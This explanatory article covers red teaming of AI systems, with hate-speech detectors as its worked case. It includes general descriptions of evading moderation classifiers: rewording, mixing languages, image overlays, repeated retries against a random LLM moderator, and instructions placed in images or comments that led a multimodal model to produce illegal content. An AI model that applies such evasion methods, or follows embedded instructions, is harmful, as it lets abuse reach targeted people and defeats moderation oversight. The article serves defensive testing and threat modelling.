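# Red teaming AI systems before release, with hate-speech detection as the case

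## Red teams, hate speech and the classifiers that look for it

Red teaming tests a system by having an authorised group act as its adversary, so that the owners can find and fix its weak points. Armies and computer-security teams used it long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. A hate-speech detector is a program that scores or labels text for attacks on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. Before its owners release one, a red team considers how someone who wants to spread hate could evade or misuse it. That person could reword a post so that the detector misses it but readers still understand it. Less obviously, they could get the detector to flag harmless posts by the people they target.

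### From war games to computer networks

The "red" in "red team" comes from the Cold War. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three such games at the RAND Corporation, a think tank then working for the US Air Force. In one of them, set in northern Europe in 1966, a RED team played the Soviet Union, a BLUE team played the United States and Norway, and a CONTROL team played every other country. On two successive afternoons, the teams withdrew for about an hour at a time to write contingency plans, then revealed them to each other, and CONTROL ruled on what would have happened. Averch and Lavin did not think such games could predict a crisis, but they valued them for finding problems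 that deserved further study, which is about as much as most later red teams can promise.

The method spread to computer networks through exercises such as Eligible Receiver 97, which the US Department of Defense ran in June 1997. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified documents. A red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. It used off-the-shelf equipment and tools that were common on the internet, and still got far enough into military networks to seriously degrade command and control. Keith Abernethy, the team's chief targeting officer, said in the after-action video that they had the defenders on the run by the third day and had played only about 30% of what they could have. A Marine general who observed the exercise noted that it was hard to tell ordinary crime from a directed attack, which made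 it hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command.

By 2003 the Pentagon's advisers were using the term more loosely. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counts devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams, alongside groups that play an enemy. Only the last kind matters for a hate-speech detector, and the board knew that these groups tend to go wrong by failing to capture the adversary's culture and producing a mirror image of themselves.

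NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a blue team that defends the system against the red team during the exercise and a neutral white team that referees. The entry also uses "blue team" for a group that reviews a network in cooperation with its owner, often before a red team arrives. For a hate-speech detector, the defenders are the engineers who maintain it and the moderators who handle what it flags.

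A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a computer system whose owners know about the test and can prepare for it. A security red team usually attacks without warning and may also deceive staff or enter the building. A penetration test of a moderation service might reveal that outsiders can steal its access keys, but it would not show whether a reworded slur gets through.

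In an ordinary accuracy test, testers run the detector over a fixed set of comments that people have already labelled and count the mistakes. Verma and colleagues compare this to the unit and regression tests that software engineers run to check known behaviour. They compare red teaming to discovering a new bug and then writing a test for it.

### What counts as hate speech

Hate speech has no universally accepted definition. As a working definition, the United Nations' *Hate Speech, Mis- and Disinformation* describes it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are", including their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender.

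Toxicity is different from hate speech. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the home page of Perspective API, a scoring service that Google is closing down, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Swearing at a referee, for example, is toxic but not hate speech. A polite argument that members of one religion should lose the vote is hate speech under the UN definition, but it could easily get a low toxicity score. Perspective therefore has a separate score for identity attacks, alongside its scores for insults, profanity and threats.

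Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured how often hateful and offensive tweets occur. They randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, with "offensive" covering insults, threats and swearing that do not attack anyone for a group characteristic. Hateful tweets averaged 0.7% of the total. Offensive tweets were more common everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese, so a detector that confuses the two can easily flag more offensive tweets than hateful ones.

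Datasets also differ in what they count as hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups, which made up 66% of the hate in their German sample. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, compare the definitions behind four other datasets. The characteristics listed for HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases, include age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but not politics. Dynamic excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Missing an attack on Green Party voters can therefore be a failure under one definition and correct behaviour under another, so a red team has to settle which definition applies before it counts failures.

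### From a comment to a decision

Most detectors take in text and output a score, usually between 0 and 1. The platform compares this score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the platform treats the text as a detection and removes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human moderator.

The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the documentation for a comment-section add-on, describes a plugin that sends each comment to Perspective for a toxicity score. The plugin warns the writer if the score is too high and rejects the comment if the score exceeds the threshold, which is 0.8 unless the site's owner changes it. If no score arrives within 300 milliseconds, the plugin skips the toxicity check. A red team would probably test this last rule early, which an accuracy test of the scoring model would not cover.

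Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. A false negative is hateful text that the detector misses, and a false positive is harmless text that it flags. Raising the threshold produces more false negatives and fewer false positives. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made a similar trade in 2025 when it stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook then acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018, while Meta claimed far fewer moderation mistakes. Those numbers don't show how much more hate stayed up.

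### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 1% are hateful. Its detector catches 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

Recall is the share of hateful comments that the detector catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, here 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%. The detector wrongly flags only one harmless comment in fifty, but harmless comments outnumber hateful ones 99 to 1, so more than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.46. Accuracy, the share of all comments that the detector handles correctly, is nearly 98%, but it is close to useless here because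 a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

On a test set in which half the comments are hateful, the same detector still has 90% recall, but the different mix of comments alone raises its precision to about 98% and its F1 to 0.94.

This effect partly explains the most striking result in *HateDay*. Tonneau and colleagues report average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random sample of real tweets. A detector that assigned scores at random would get an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful text, which is around 69% for HateCheck in English and below 1% for real tweets. The drop from 87.2% to 9.4% therefore exaggerates how much worse the detectors became at telling hate from other speech, though not what moderators would face if they relied on them.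 About a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

Platforms present these quantities in different ways. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, across all its policies, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) instead gives mistaken removals as a share of everything users posted in a quarter, which was less than 0.1%. Mistaken removals are nearly always a small share of all posts. In the example above, a site that removed every flagged comment would wrongly remove only 2% of all comments, but most of its removals would still be errors. Neither of Meta's figures measures recall.

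### From trained classifiers to LLM moderators

Until recently a detector was usually a trained classifier, a model that learns from thousands of labelled examples. It learns the definition the labellers followed, so a change of policy requires new labels and retraining. An LLM moderator is a large language model that takes a written policy and a text as input and classifies the text as breaking the policy or not. In principle the platform can change its rules by editing the written policy.

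Paschalides and colleagues found that their trained classifiers, the older approach, did worse on datasets they had not been trained on. Their F1 score, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, fell by up to 54 points on a 100-point scale. Giving a model the dataset's own definition of hate speech as a written policy changed up to 28% of its answers. This significantly improved agreement with the human labels in 29% of the comparisons, but reduced it in another 29%.

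Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether LLMs apply the specific rule they are given. On a sample of 20,000 news-site comments with broad, mixed labels, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% of the unsafe ones. When the rule concerned only the writer's harmful intent, it caught 25% of the comments that broke the rule, though its overall accuracy was 92%. The 25% is a rough figure because the researchers derived the labels for that test from another model's ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model. The results are still informative because they show a pattern across the four models tested, which overreacted to rude words in jokes and quotations and missed hostility that the writer only implied.

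Meta is quickly moving to LLMs anyway. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports the company's statement that AI already did half of its content review in June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the share would pass 90% for some content formats by the end of the year. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises complaints from Meta employees that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since the company's figures are averages and the staff were describing particular languages and cases. The Oversight Board's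 *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research into how platforms should use such models, but has no findings yet.

### Why a good average says little about an attacker

A detector's average score measures how well it performs on text that resembles the test set, but people trying to evade the detector have no reason to write such text.

In the example of the million comments, 200 of the 10,000 hateful ones might use a coded expression that the detector always misses. Overall recall would still be 90%, so nobody could spot the problem from that number. If the expression then spread to half of all hateful comments, the detector would still catch about 92% of the rest, but overall recall would fall to about 46%. The pre-release test score would not reflect this drop, because the test set would be unchanged.

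Coded language is also under-researched. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 30.4% of them fully addressed implicit hate, which relies on sarcasm, stereotypes or references that insiders understand.

Some test sets do include hostile text. Annotators wrote the texts in Dynamic over four rounds of trying to fool older hate-speech classifiers. In the comparison by Paschalides and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.90 on these texts, well above its 0.68 on ordinary comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. That is good evidence that a current LLM can handle the tricks that beat older classifiers. But the annotators never saw how GPT-6 Sol responded, whereas a user of a platform that runs it can learn from each post which wordings stay up.

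## What carries over from computer security to AI

Facebook found out in 2019 how quickly users learn this way. People were getting nude pictures past Instagram's image filter by laying dots or a grid over the skin. When the company caught on, these users switched to other shapes and patterns, according to The Hustle's *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn* (2020).

### Facebook's risk-a-thon

Facebook already knew about the image-filter evasion. Its employees had found it in 2018 during a three-day "risk-a-thon", an internal contest to defeat the company's own moderation systems, which WIRED described in July 2020. Facebook left it unfixed until Instagram users discovered it too. Contestants also found that mixing languages confused the hate-speech filters. The Hustle still described that weakness in the present tense in July 2020, which is weak evidence that Facebook had left it unfixed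 too.

Facebook founded an AI red team after this. *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers* (2023) dates the team to 2019 and mentions other internal contests in which hackers tried to get hate speech, nudity, misinformation and deepfakes past the filters on Facebook and Instagram. Cristian Canton Ferrer, one of the team's managers, had previously managed teams that worked on detecting harmful content, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Cristian Canton*.

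Canton Ferrer, in *Abuses and misuses of AI*, a set of slides from about 2020, lists what the team did. It looked for feasible attacks on systems already in use, ranked them, imagined worst cases and tried to convince the people in charge that these mattered. It left the defences to the blue team. For the ranking, the slides give a formula:

AI risk = severity × likelihood

Severity includes financial loss, leaks of private data, bad publicity, harm to people and the cost of a response. Likelihood depends on how easily someone could discover the attack, what resources it would take and how motivated they would be to carry it out. The dots and grids should have scored high on likelihood, because they required only a photo editor, plenty of people had a motive, and colleagues had thought of them within three days. Facebook may have judged the severity to be low, since a nude picture on Instagram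 usually does less damage than a data leak. Either way, the contest worked as intended, and the failure came later, in deciding what to fix.

Canton Ferrer also worked on attacks against detectors of hateful memes, which combine a picture with a caption. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who knows more about the detector than an ordinary user but less than its engineers. On average, changing only the image caused errors in 45% of cases, and changing only characters in the text caused errors in 30%. Changing both caused errors in up to 73%. Because the 73% is a maximum, it overstates the advantage of combining the two attacks, and the classifiers are six years old. Still, a red team that only reworded the captions would have missed that these detectors were more vulnerable to changes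 in the image.

In 2018, before most companies had considered an AI red team, a group of AI and security researchers outside Facebook urged AI developers to use red teams extensively, especially for critical systems. They also asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system, and whether red teams could find most of the serious weaknesses or there were too many ways to attack.

Two years later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) called Facebook the first company in the industry with an AI red team. They interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems against attack, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" next to phishing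 and malware. Asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Only two chose adversarial examples, the family of altered inputs that includes the dots and grids. The sample was small and included just one social media analytics firm, so a survey of platforms might have ranked the attacks differently.

### A security exercise, step by step

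*How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the usual security exercise, in which people with offensive hacking skills try to get into a particular physical or digital target without the access they would normally need. The exercise begins with authorisation, followed by reconnaissance, attack, reporting, repair and retesting. Each step has a counterpart for a hate-speech detector, though some counterparts are much harder to carry out.

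**Authorisation.** Before testing begins, a security team and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement, which are written limits on what the team may attack, how, and for how long. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) adds that the rules should specify which attackers the team will imitate and when it may publish its findings, and should protect the team legally. For a hate-speech detector, the rules must also specify the model version, the languages, the definition of hate speech and whether the team may post on the live platform, where real people could read its hateful test posts. Testing on a private copy avoids this, but the copy may lack the spam filters, rate limits and user reports that a real attacker has to get past.

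Testers also need protection. Sinha and colleagues advise limiting their exposure to distressing material and offering them recovery services. Network testers seldom need either, but people who spend weeks writing and reading hate speech might well need both.

**Reconnaissance.** In a network exercise, the team then maps which machines it can reach, what software they run and which known weaknesses that software has. For a detector, the team finds out what happens to a post before the model scores it, which languages the model's training data includes, and what users see when a post is blocked. For example, anyone who reads the comment plugin's documentation can learn that it skips its toxicity check when a score is late, without having to send a hateful comment.

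AI researchers seem to neglect preparation before an attack. Sinha and colleagues used an earlier review of both fields to compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on security red teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning with the system's owner, scanning, or analysing vulnerabilities before the attack. The security papers, in turn, reported no attacks on AI components. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, though, because many present a new attack and have no client, and a company's team may do careful reconnaissance without publishing it.

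A network attacker usually has to break in and then move from one machine to the next. Someone attacking a hate-speech detector can often start with an ordinary account, which gives them black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but not the system's inner workings. The attack succeeds if a hateful post stays up and readers understand it.

An attacker could still break in by stealing a moderator's password, or file false reports in the hope that the company will train its next model on them. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for overlooking easier ways to achieve the same goal. Their example is research on getting chatbots to produce forbidden content that a web search would find anyway. A hate-speech team makes the same mistake if it spends a month on clever rewordings while the platform doesn't check captions inside images.

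Security teams have a shared way of reporting weaknesses. Each publicly known weakness gets a number in a database called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and usually a severity score out of 10. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer with a score of 7.5. Anyone who runs the browser can look up the number and see whether the flaw affects them. Siva Kumar and colleagues could not say how to score a weakness in machine learning, and organisations had no means of scanning their own models for known ones. Canton Ferrer's formula helps a company rank its own problems, but the same score need not mean the same thing at Facebook and at another company.

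Poor reporting can leave other companies exposed. Sinha and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness. The same could easily happen to two platforms that use the same model to detect hate speech, because what gets past the model on one would probably get past it on the other.

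Companies can often repair a flaw in ordinary software with a small change to the code, which they send out as a patch. Machine learning has no standard equivalent. When users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages in 2016, Microsoft suspended it. A platform can hardly suspend its hate-speech detector, so its engineers have to choose among partial repairs. They can retrain the model on the new evasions, clean up the text before it reaches the model, lower the threshold for flagging a post, or send doubtful posts to human moderators. If the moderator is an LLM, they can also reword the policy.

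Someone also needs the time and authority to make the repair. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) warns that finding vulnerabilities "isn’t useful unless there’s a plan" and resources for dealing with them. Facebook's image filter is a clear example.

After a system is patched, a security team repeats its attack, and if the attack fails, the team has good reason to think that hole is closed. Repeating the same hateful post against a retrained detector gives much weaker evidence, because the detector may have learned little beyond that post. The team needs to test new variants of the same trick. It also needs to rerun the ordinary accuracy test and check harmless posts, since retraining can change the score of any text. Siva Kumar and colleagues saw no clear way to confirm that a repaired model performs as well as the old one without sharing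 its weakness. They point to earlier research showing that inputs designed to fool one model often fool another.

Companies have not made it easy for outsiders to check whether they fix the problems red teams find. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined public accounts of six exercises on AI models and often could not tell whether the developers had done enough.

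### Weaknesses without a patch

Once an engineer finds the code that causes a software bug, she can usually correct it. But a detector's mistakes come from everything it learned from its examples, so there is no single line to fix when it misses a post in two languages. Engineers can add bilingual posts to the training data, which will probably help, but the detector may still miss posts in another pair of languages. Similarly, on Instagram, training the filter against dots did not protect it against other shapes. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress in making the classifiers robust.

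Sinha and colleagues don't think unpatchable weaknesses set AI apart from the rest of computing. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Security engineers cope by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder and layering defences. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also recommend that red teams record each unpatchable weakness as a class and list specific attacks under it. For example, "mixed languages" would be a class and a particular Hindi and English wording would be one entry, so fixing that entry would not close the class.

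The comparison is reassuring only up to a point. Exploiting Spectre takes considerable expertise, whereas bilingual people mix languages every day.

### Harms that people define differently

If a red team reads a company's payroll files without permission, everyone involved agrees that it got in, but agreement about hate speech is harder to reach. Feffer and colleagues call risks such as hate speech "dissentive" because people may disagree about how to define them and how dangerous they are. They call leaks of private information "consentive" because, in their view, nobody would accept such leaks in any context. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither.

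The conclusion that researchers have put too much effort into dissentive risks seems too strong. People disagree about where hate speech begins, but hardly anyone disputes that a call to murder a religious minority counts as hate speech. A platform also has a written policy, and a red team can test a detector against that policy without believing that the policy is right. But when the team reports a failure rate, it must say whose definition it used.

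For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing language models. They argue that a red team defines what counts as harmful through its choice of prompts, categories and measures. They also write that formal red-team procedures rarely cover coded hate speech, although the people it targets may worry about it more than developers do.

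### Failures without an attacker

Security red teams imitate attackers. OpenAI uses the term "red teaming" more broadly. In a talk summarised by the company, Lama Ahmad said that its red teaming also covers normal use that leads to bad results.

A person who wants to spread hate can switch languages to confuse a hate-speech filter, but many bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence because that is how they talk. If the filter is unreliable on such posts, it may miss hate aimed at bilingual communities and wrongly flag their jokes and quarrels, even when nobody is trying to evade it. A red team that only looks for evasion would record the misses but could overlook the false alarms.

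Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that AI red teams inherited a focus on hostile actors from security, and that this focus pushes aside harms that involve no attacker. They cite research in which language models attributed more negative stereotypes and less prestigious jobs to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. An ordinary accuracy test could find such a problem if its designers thought to include the dialect, so red teams may not have to take on every case. But somebody has to think of including the dialect, and a red team with members who speak it is more likely to do so.

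### Results that change from one run to the next

Many software bugs appear every time someone repeats the same steps, but an AI model behaves less predictably. *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, DEF CON's announcement of a 2023 contest at a hacker conference, describes AI as "a stochastic component of software" that "is allowed to make a small amount of mistakes". The organisers expected this to change how people hunt for bugs, report them and get paid for them. If the owner of a hate-speech detector already accepts some mistakes, a single hateful post that it misses may not count as a bug.

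A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time until engineers retrain it. But an LLM moderator may generate its answer partly at random, so it can block a post on Monday and allow an identical one on Tuesday.

Suppose a reworded post gets past such a moderator 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who submits it *n* times has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once, which is 64% for 20 attempts. A tester who tries the post once would most likely report that the moderator works.

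The same arithmetic means that retesting takes many attempts. If a repair changes nothing, 20 retests in a row will still come out clean 36% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs 59 clean attempts for a single wording. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend designing exercises to account for this uncertainty, with randomised tests and varied conditions.

### The dispute over what AI red teaming should be

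By 2023, "AI red teaming" often meant getting a chatbot to produce something it shouldn't. CSET notes that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to security red teaming, and that the narrow meaning leaves out AI systems that are not language models. A trained hate-speech classifier could easily be left out, since it outputs a score and doesn't converse.

Feffer and colleagues worry that "red teaming" is now used so loosely that people can be reassured by the term without learning anything from it. The six exercises they examined, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and a range of models at DEF CON, had different aims, methods and kinds of testers. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release a model. Only half of the public accounts included specific examples of the findings. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer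 in force, mentioned red teaming eight times. Its definition named broad kinds of flaws, such as discriminatory outputs and possible misuse, but didn't specify how to structure an exercise or who besides the developers should take part. Feffer and colleagues write that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", protection that is mostly for show.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that a red team can make a laboratory more trustworthy, but only to the extent that it demonstrably uses effective methods. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed, which eases the fears of the public, governments and investors.

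The fact that no exercise stopped a release is weaker evidence that red teaming is theatre than it seems, because an exercise also succeeds when it finds a problem that the developers fix before release. Feffer and colleagues also report that in every case the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which suggests the exercises were more than theatre. And they relied on public documents, so they could not know what the companies did in private. Their complaint about secrecy still holds, because an outsider who hears only that a detector "was red-teamed" cannot tell whether the exercise was thorough or cursory. They propose a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, including who is in charge of carrying out the repairs, which would have been useful to ask at Facebook in 2018.

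Sinha and colleagues propose defining the term more precisely by treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of security red teaming. Three people, including Feffer and Sinha, worked on both this paper and the "security theater" paper, so the proposal reads more like a remedy for the earlier complaint than a rebuttal of it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) had already suggested that AI red teams could grow naturally out of the security community if they acquired new expertise. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) relays similar advice to adopt security's structured stages and improve communication between red teams and system owners.

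The best argument for this view is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model, the software around it or the connection between the two. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. In the comment plugin, for instance, the scoring model and the time limit may each work as intended, yet a comment can go unchecked if the model doesn't score it in time. A team that knows only about models, or only about networks, could miss this problem.

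Critics reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some of them want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the systems differ, their weaknesses do not, because an adversary will exploit weaknesses in either. That argument applies to adversaries, but it does little for the bilingual user whose joke gets flagged, or for a dispute over whether attacks on political parties count as hate speech, since neither involves an adversary to imitate. Sinha and colleagues allow for harms to society and suggest consulting psychologists or sociologists about them, but it is fair to ask how much the security framework still helps with such harms.

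Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, regard red teaming as critical thinking about the whole social and technical system, and argue that AI companies have narrowed it to probing finished models. They propose red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, and would include lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as engineers. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Throughout, it would ask which of the organisation's own choices and omissions might make the system fail once people use it.

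Facebook's experience supports their argument better than any of their own examples. Its contestants probed the filters successfully, but users still got past one because of how the company had ranked its problems. More probing would not have revealed the fault in that ranking. Similarly, if a company decides to launch a detector in a language that none of its moderators speak, it has made its most serious mistake before there is a model to test.

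Their historical argument is weaker. They present critical thinking as the original purpose of red teaming, but by their own account, the modern framework for challenging assumptions came from a US Army school set up in the 2000s. The earlier teams, at RAND in the 1960s and the National Security Agency in 1997, played an enemy. There is also a practical objection. Sinha and colleagues call the imitation of adversaries "the defining feature of red-teaming", and without it, an exercise that covers every decision from conception to retirement is difficult to tell apart from a design review, an audit or good management. It would also be difficult to say when such an exercise was finished or whether it had failed.

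Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to borrow heavily from computer security, including its disclosure procedures and shared catalogues of attacks. They admit that these methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on the people around them.

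## How a team imagines a malicious user

Computer security also has methods for deciding which adversaries to imitate and what they would try. A red team can't test an editor's fear that "trolls will get round the filter" until it is turned into a more specific claim, such as "a person with one free account and no special software can post abuse of a named columnist within 20 attempts".

The team writes a threat model, which describes who the malicious user is, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have. The team then works out a misuse path, the sequence of steps that takes this user from ordinary access to a harmful result. It also notes which weakness each step relies on and who would be harmed.

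### Microsoft's scheme

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft's AI red team records all this. Their scheme has five parts:

- the system, which is the whole model or application under test
- the actor, the person the team imitates
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, which range from the broad stages of an attack down to the exact steps for repeating it
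- the weakness that makes the attack possible
- the impact, such as stolen data or hateful content

In one operation, the team imagined a hostile user attacking a model that takes pictures and text as input. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when the team typed the request, but often complied when the team put the instructions in a picture. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training and the impact as the generation of illegal content.

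The actor need not be hostile. In another operation, the team played an average user who asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without mentioning their genders. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand to look for bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't looking for it than when an attacker had to work to get it.

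Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, the last item in the scheme, and working backwards, because a team that starts from attack techniques is less likely to find problems that matter in the real world. They then ask what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, an LLM moderator can follow instructions, so the team should test it with comments that contain instructions to the moderator. The same test would be pointless on a trained classifier, which can't follow instructions.

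They also recommend trying simple attacks first, since real attackers do. They cite a study of 100 web pages that seemed to have evaded a detector of phishing sites, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping images or stretching a logo. Verma and colleagues point out that anyone can type into an application, while tampering with a model's training is more likely to be the work of an insider or an intelligence agency. A newspaper with one week for testing should probably spend it on attacks that require only typing into the application.

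### Tools for working out the steps

Software engineers describe each normal function of a program as a use case, such as "a reader posts a comment". A misuse case describes how someone could use that function to cause harm. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen used a template for misuse cases that includes "capture points", where the owner could prevent or detect the misuse. For an abusive comment, these might be the filter, a limit on repeated attempts and the moderator.

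An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. At an OR node, any one branch is enough, while an AND node requires all of them. Sindre and Opdahl (2005) note in *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases* that their misuse-case notation has a direct equivalent for OR but no explicit one for AND.

The difference matters when the team estimates how long an attack would take. An OR node takes as long as its quickest branch, and an AND node takes as long as all its branches combined. Suppose it takes an hour to find an abusive wording that the filter misses, and ten hours to open 50 accounts. Flooding a comment section requires both, so it takes eleven hours, while posting one abusive comment from an existing account takes only one. Making new accounts harder to open would deter flooding but not single comments.

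A *persona non grata* is a made-up person who misuses the system. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds one by asking about motivation, goals, skills and misuse cases. Her example is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority. The authority later turned him down for a job, so he uses stolen equipment to release sewage into parks and rivers. Mead based Mike on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted over such an attack in 2000.

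Security Cards, a deck from the University of Washington, are meant to broaden a group's brainstorming. They cover human impact and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. The group sorts the cards for each topic by how relevant and risky they are for its system. The resources cards might prompt people who have thought only about insults to ask who has legal power over the newspaper.

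STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, works more like a checklist. The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, then checks each element for up to six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team using it would probably notice a badly protected log of readers' comments. But a harasser who posts a reworded insult from his own account is hard to place in any of the six categories, because he is using the site much as its designers intended.

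Some of these tools suit people who are not engineers. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), researchers had 38 undergraduates try three kinds of diagram. Attack-defence trees, which add the owner's countermeasures to an attack tree, were broadly acceptable to users with a limited technical background, so a newspaper's moderators could probably draw one themselves.

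### A newspaper's comment filter

Suppose a newspaper is about to release a hate-speech filter for its comment section. Readers register for free with an email address. The filter rejects any comment that scores above a set threshold and tells the writer immediately. Readers can report published comments, and three reports hide a comment until a moderator checks it. The moderators go home at 10 p.m. The newspaper logs rejected comments to improve the filter.

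The system here is the whole comment section. The table fills in the rest of the misuse path for five people.

| Actor | Goal | Access, skill and budget | Steps | Weakness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone harasser | Make a columnist read abuse under her own articles | One free account, spare evenings, no technical skill | Posts abuse, sees the rejection, rewords it and tries again | Instant feedback and unlimited attempts | The columnist reads the abuse and may stop writing |
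| Organised campaign | Drive a minority out of the comment section | Dozens of accounts, a private chat group, a little money | Members share wordings that got through, then post together at night | The filter scores each comment separately, and no moderator is on duty | Readers from the minority leave, or the newspaper closes its comments |
| Person who wants an opponent silenced | Make a rival's comments disappear | Own account and two friends' accounts | All three report the rival's harmless comments | Three reports hide a comment automatically | An innocent person cannot take part |
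| Official who wants a list of dissenters | Learn who criticises the government | Legal powers and staff, no account needed | Demands the log, which includes angry comments about ministers | The log links comments to email addresses, and nobody deletes old entries | Readers lose their jobs or face arrest |
| Ordinary user | Tell other readers about abuse he suffered | One free account, no wish to evade anything | Quotes the insult, and the filter rejects his comment | The filter cannot reliably tell quoting from attacking, and he has no way to appeal | He gives up, and readers don't hear about the abuse |

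Only the harasser and the campaign need to fool the filter, so a team that thought only about evasion would have missed the other three rows of the table.

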